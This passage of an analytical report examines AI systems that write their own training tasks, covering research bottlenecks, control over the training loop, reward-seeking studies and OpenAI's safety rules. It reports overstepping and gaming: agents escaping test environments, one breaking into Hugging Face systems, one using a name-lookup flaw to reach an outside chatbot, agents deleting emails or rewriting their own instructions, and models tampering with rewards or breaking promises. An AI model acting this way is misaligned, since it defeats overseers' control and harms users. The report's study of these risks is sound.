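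People can be a bottleneck too. The Decoder reports that human code review has become one at Anthropic. If review takes 20% of the time and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only about 3.6 times as fast (1/(0.2 + 0.08)). In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't match the growth in code and experiments. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

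Choosing what to work on may be harder to automate than doing the work. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research based on the literature up to 2025 and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test would penalise a good idea that nobody else had, so it measures resemblance to human researchers as much as quality.

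*Research is exploration* argues that good judgement about experiments comes from seeing the results of earlier ones, and goes out of date as research moves into unfamiliar territory. If so, an automated researcher would keep needing new, real results to keep its judgement current, however well it had learned from past ones.

The supply of training environments could be a separate limit on capability gains. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that its combined index of model capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, it found that the measures showing acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and cautioned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The index is consistent with companies being partway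 through using up a large new pool of checkable tasks, but also with the skills spreading to tasks that are harder to check.

Good tasks are expensive to make by hand. Each *TasteVal* task took an average of 30 hours to design and build, and people and AI systems then tried to break it. Training tasks can be cruder, and a company can pay for thousands of them. But as models improve, useful tasks get longer. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person can complete about 267 tasks of 27 human hours in a month, one after another, but only about 27 tasks of 270 hours. Running ten agents in parallel restores the number of attempts at ten times the cost, but each result still takes just as long to arrive, so there are fewer chances to learn from one attempt before starting the next.

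AI could also write the environments, and the evidence from self-play bears on forecasts of acceleration here. Code-writing models can already produce any number of environments, but those that GPT-6 Astra generated for a small model did not improve it on average. The equation for the feedback loop has no separate term for a shortage of good environments. A shortage would appear as a rise in β, possibly a sudden one, after years in which people had supplied enough of them.

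### Observations that would shift a forecast

The most informative evidence would come from a long training run in which a strong model wrote and checked all its own tasks, with an outside test of its ability after each round. Companies could run this experiment now, but several other signs are easier to observe.

| What to watch | Would support faster gains | Would support a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
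| Closed self-play | Scores on outside tests keep rising for dozens of rounds | More compute only brings the peak forward |
| Tasks designed by AI | Evaluators adopt them, and other models learn from them | Most repeat old tasks or have faulty answers |
| Work that is hard to check | Gains catch up with those in coding and mathematics | The gap keeps widening |
| Real work inside companies | Task lengths grow as fast as on benchmarks | They grow much more slowly |
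| Cost of new environments | Falls for a given gain in ability | Rises faster than spending on compute |
| Research with flat compute | Progress keeps its pace | Researchers wait longer for experiments |
| Mathematics | Models pose questions that lead to new theory | Proofs continue, but people still supply the questions |

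## Who controls what such systems learn?

The people who train a chess program by self-play decide what it learns through the rules of chess, which determine who wins, even though they don't choose its opponents or positions. When a language model writes its own exercises and marks the answers, the model instead determines much of what it learns.

### Where decisions enter the loop

Seven parts of a training loop affect what the learner becomes good at. The table shows what people hand over when they automate each part, and what they can still check or stop.

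| Part of the loop | What passes to the model | What people can still inspect or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Space of possible tasks | Which kinds of task can exist at all | The simulator or software on which the tasks run |
| Generator | Which tasks come up, and how often | Samples of tasks and counts by topic |
| Filter for what is interesting | What is worth learning | The filter's instructions and the tasks it rejected |
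| Verifier | What counts as a correct answer | A sample of its verdicts, compared with independent checks |
| Reward | How to trade success against other aims | The scoring formula and the attempts that scored highest |
| Outside data | What to look up | The list of sources and the network connection |
| Compute | How long to train, and on what | The budget and the off switch |

People often keep control of one part of the environment while giving up control of another. In the Craftax experiments, a language model wrote the levels, but people had fixed the game engine. People control less in Autoverse, where the rules and rewards evolve too.

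Generated tasks are easy to inspect. A simple count by topic showed how repetitive R-Zero's questions had become. Reading every task is much harder. *SPADE* produced about 2,400 environments in one run, and at ten minutes each a person would need 400 hours to review them. A random sample of 100 would take about 17 hours. The sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one seriously flawed environment if 1% of them were flawed, but a chance of under 10% if only 0.1% were.

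Choosing the filter for what is interesting is a less visible decision. Hughes and colleagues suggest placing a "proxy observer" inside the system, such as a language model that guides exploration towards what people would find new and worth knowing. They warn that without good guidance, a system exploring all of mathematics could end up producing only obscure theorems. But the proxy's selections then replace people's own judgment, and those people may never see what it discarded.

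Automating the verifier can unintentionally change the goal of training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes isolated test environments (sandboxes) in which an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. Suppose people would want an agent to finish in 70% of situations and to stop and ask in the other 30%. The scorer rewards finishing in all of them, so an agent trained there has no reason to learn when to stop, even though the people who built the sandbox want it to.

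Some scorers also have loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested language models in four games with built-in flaws, including one where the model could tamper with its reward and one where it evaluated itself. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

Control over compute is the crudest of the seven kinds of control. Someone who can switch off a run but cannot read its tasks can prevent the learner from learning the wrong thing only by ending all of its learning.

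### Who gains power if learning needs outside material

How much each control matters depends on whether a system can keep improving in a closed loop, without new input from outside. If it can't, the people who supply documents, environments, user requests or laboratory access can influence what it learns, and can slow its progress by withholding them. If it can, the company needs nothing from these people, and the main remaining controls are compute and the verifier.

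The outside material that has helped language models, such as *SPADE*'s documents, came from fixed collections, which suggests a position between these two. A supplier of a fixed collection has power only until the buyer has a copy. Most of *SPADE*'s documents were probably still unused, so its developers could have continued for some time without asking anyone for more. Suppliers keep their power for longer if the learner needs fresh material, such as the results of new experiments.

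Similarly, a company that buys training environments from another firm lets that firm choose the tasks and usually the scoring. Good environments take a lot of work. Each *TasteVal* task required 30 hours, and at that rate one person would need about 15 years to make 1,000. This gives companies a strong incentive to have models write environments instead. Results so far are mixed, so human designers still have some bargaining power, but part of it could pass to whoever owns the documents and the model that turns them into tasks.

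Mathematics is closer to the closed case. Anyone can run a proof checker, so controlling the verifier gives nobody much power over what others prove. The remaining questions are which statements to try to prove and who has enough compute to try.

The internet is the largest source of outside material. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues proposed using it as a training environment because it is rich, keeps growing and reflects human interests. But according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most capable models with no internet connection. A company can still give a model stored web pages, but then its staff decide what goes into the collection and when to update it.

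Cutting the connection is difficult, because a learner may obtain outside information that nobody meant to supply. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent was working on a training task that involved searching for information. It found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. Anyone who controls a learner by withholding information therefore has to keep testing the barrier.

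### Unpredictable by design

Companies that want discoveries want systems that can surprise their designers, but that unpredictability worries safety researchers. Hughes and colleagues call open-ended systems "increasingly unpredictable by design" and add that many lack a well-defined objective that people could adjust.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, divide the problem into three levels:

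- The ideal objective is what the designer really wants, including that the system does no harm.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually rewards.
- The agent's incentives are what the resulting agent pursues.

An ordinary learner can go wrong between the first two levels. For example, a robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its bag and keep collecting the same dirt. The gap is wider in open-ended search, because designers reward something like novelty or survival, hoping that useful abilities will follow. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control, which nobody could have predicted from the reward.

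Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, turn the worry into a formula. Let M_t be everything an observer has learned from the system's output up to time t, and let h(A) be the harm done by a later product A. The estimated risk is

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

and the observer accepts A as safe if the risk is below some limit ε. The trouble is that a product from next week may pass while one from next year would not, so a single test before release says little about a system that keeps changing.

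This is a good argument for repeated testing, but it doesn't show that open-ended systems must be dangerous. A system can be hard to predict and still be harmless. Unpredictability can also be limited to details, as when AlphaZero's opponents can't predict its next move but can predict that they will lose. Open-ended systems are learnable by definition, so an observer who keeps watching can predict later outputs better than one who stopped at time t. The argument is also weaker for systems that stop producing new things. A loop that stalls after nine rounds is easier to supervise, but also less useful, because it no longer produces anything new.

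Sheth and colleagues give two examples involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own accounts. In one, the agent shortened its record of the conversation, which removed an instruction to ask before acting, and it began deleting its user's emails. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and nobody noticed the effects for two weeks. Neither agent was training on a curriculum it had made, so the incidents are evidence about agents that can lose or rewrite their instructions, and about how long a gradual change can go unnoticed, rather than about endless novelty.

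### Ways to steer, and what they cost

Several proposals would keep people involved without requiring them to check every output. A monitor that needs little compute could screen all outputs and pass doubtful ones to a better monitor or a person. Designers could limit how much more complex each output may be than the last, or keep exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. Hughes and colleagues want systems to explain themselves to human observers and point out unexpected results.

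Staying close to known behaviour could remove much of the benefit. POET's walkers learned to cross some hard courses only after training on other courses that no planner would have chosen, and a rule that allowed only small, approved steps might have excluded those detours. Sheth and colleagues argue more generally that safety, speed and novelty cannot all be maximised, and that improving two of them makes the third worse, but they do not demonstrate this. A faster monitor, for instance, could improve safety without reducing speed or novelty. The trade-off does exist, however, whenever people are the slowest part of the process.

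They also suggest overseers that evolve along with the system they watch. But KataGo mostly learned narrow defences from its arms race, so an overseer trained in the same way might recognise every kind of misbehaviour it had already seen and miss new kinds. People or systems outside the arms race would need to test it.

But narrow training isn't always safer. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the standard thought experiment in which a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the planet to make them. They argue that much of what people value, including art, justice and friendships that don't help anyone reproduce, exists because humans did not stay bound to evolution's single criterion. Holding a system strictly to a slightly wrong objective could therefore be worse than giving it a broad objective and controlling it loosely.

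Humans are glad to have escaped evolution's criterion, but the designer of an open-ended system is in evolution's position and may not like what the system comes to value instead. A more practical risk is that narrow training leaves blind spots, such as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones. Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended search can make other systems more robust by finding such weaknesses, but they object to releasing it where failures could be severe before anyone has studied how it fails.

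### Does the curriculum affect what a model aims for?

Two models can earn identical scores even if one does what its developers intended and the other does whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of text suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

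Simply telling a model what the grader likes is a poor test, because the model may not believe it. Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style, f, and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

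grader gap = (share of f when the grader prefers f) − (share of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

If the copies used style f in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

They applied this test to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended on what it thought the grader wanted. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish its task without the tool. Beliefs about the grader affected whether the model kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

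As a check, the researchers ran the test on a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to exploit its graders. In one coding style, its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second such model, which had learned this behavior less strongly, changed much less.

The o3 result comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect, but it doesn't refute the original finding, because the two models differ in many ways, including how they were trained.

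Neither experiment varied the curriculum, so they don't show which kinds of tasks encourage reward-seeking. For that, researchers have turned to a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. If z measures a trait and w is how strongly training reinforces an attempt, then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / (average w) + change during transmission

The first term is positive when attempts with more of the trait earn more reward. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts have some trait, and these succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 50% of the time. If each attempt's share of the next round is proportional to its success, the trait's share grows to 11.8% after one round, 41% after ten and 81% after twenty. This happens even if the trait doesn't cause the success, as long as it occurs alongside whatever does.

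*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a model learning to solve school math problems. The researchers tracked patterns of activity inside the network and found that a pattern's early correlation with reward was associated with whether it later strengthened or weakened. The patterns stopped changing early, while the model's accuracy kept improving, so a test of ability alone would not have shown when they changed.

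Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. More variety leaves fewer chances to reinforce a trick that works in only one environment. If 10,000 rewarded attempts are spread evenly over ten environments, such a trick can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, the limit falls to ten, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced up to 10,000 times.

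*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, sufficiently diverse training can make it dominant.

Varied environments are among the best remedies for plateaus, but they may also encourage a learner to work out what its graders reward. Variety favors strategies that work in every environment, which include both seeking reward and doing the intended task. Reward-seeking gains the advantage where a grader rewards something its designers did not intend. A company that added environments without checking their graders would therefore take a greater risk than one that checked them, and checking is harder when a generator writes thousands of tasks along with their scoring rules.

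### What the rules cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025 requires safeguards during development only if a model reaches the "Critical" level for some dangerous capability. An internal group advises on safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Under these rules alone, a model below the Critical level could write its own curriculum without triggering any requirement before release.

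OpenAI tightened its practices after July 2026, when one of its research models got out of a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the new practices. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), models must pass a safety review before employees use them outside the research environment, and another before public release. Monitors watch all activity by the most capable research models. OpenAI has also delayed models that needed more time to meet its standards.

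OpenAI's *Control Room* describes an off switch that covers every research job that runs a model, including those that generate attempts for training. It can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, and the output also stops if the switch fails. In August, OpenAI had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run.

These rules control where a model trains, who monitors it and how quickly they can stop it. EconoTimes mentions no rule about who may write the training tasks or the graders. A model that wrote itself a misleading curriculum inside a secure environment, without trying to escape, might therefore break none of these rules, though its monitors could still notice odd behaviour.

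The requirement that comes closest to controlling what such systems learn is still being developed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI writes that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, and is also used in aviation and nuclear power. If a model writes its own tasks during a run, a convincing safety case would have to explain how the company knows what those tasks teach.

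Outside assessors could check such an explanation. METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the July incident, and Apollo Research has announced a pilot of evaluations embedded at OpenAI. METR has also worked inside Anthropic, but Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. Assessors can find out what a finished model does by testing it, but they will have more trouble finding out why if they aren't allowed to read its training tasks.

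Government rules bear less directly on who controls what these systems learn. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the European Union's AI Act, relies on legal thresholds for compute. Such a threshold can cover a large training run regardless of who wrote its tasks, but it doesn't determine what the tasks should be. In the United States, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, acknowledges on OpenAI's behalf that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules for managing the most serious risks. He calls for mandatory national requirements, including shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself without human direction. He says such self-improvement is not happening today and should not happen until it is safe. He also supports two California bills that would set standards for independent assessors and auditors,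 but none of his proposals addresses who writes the training tasks.

EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, and that the state wants a court to order safeguards. This case, too, concerns what the agents did outside their environments.

A rule on task generation could allow models to write tasks but require companies to store every generated task, along with the version of the model that wrote it, the grader's code and the reasons for keeping or rejecting it. Assessors could then draw their own samples, compare the grader's verdicts with human ones and look for topics that had taken over the curriculum. Sheth and colleagues warn that small early changes can lead an open-ended system to develop in a completely different way, which makes it hard to work out later how a behaviour arose. Companies may therefore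 be unable to recreate records they did not keep from the start.
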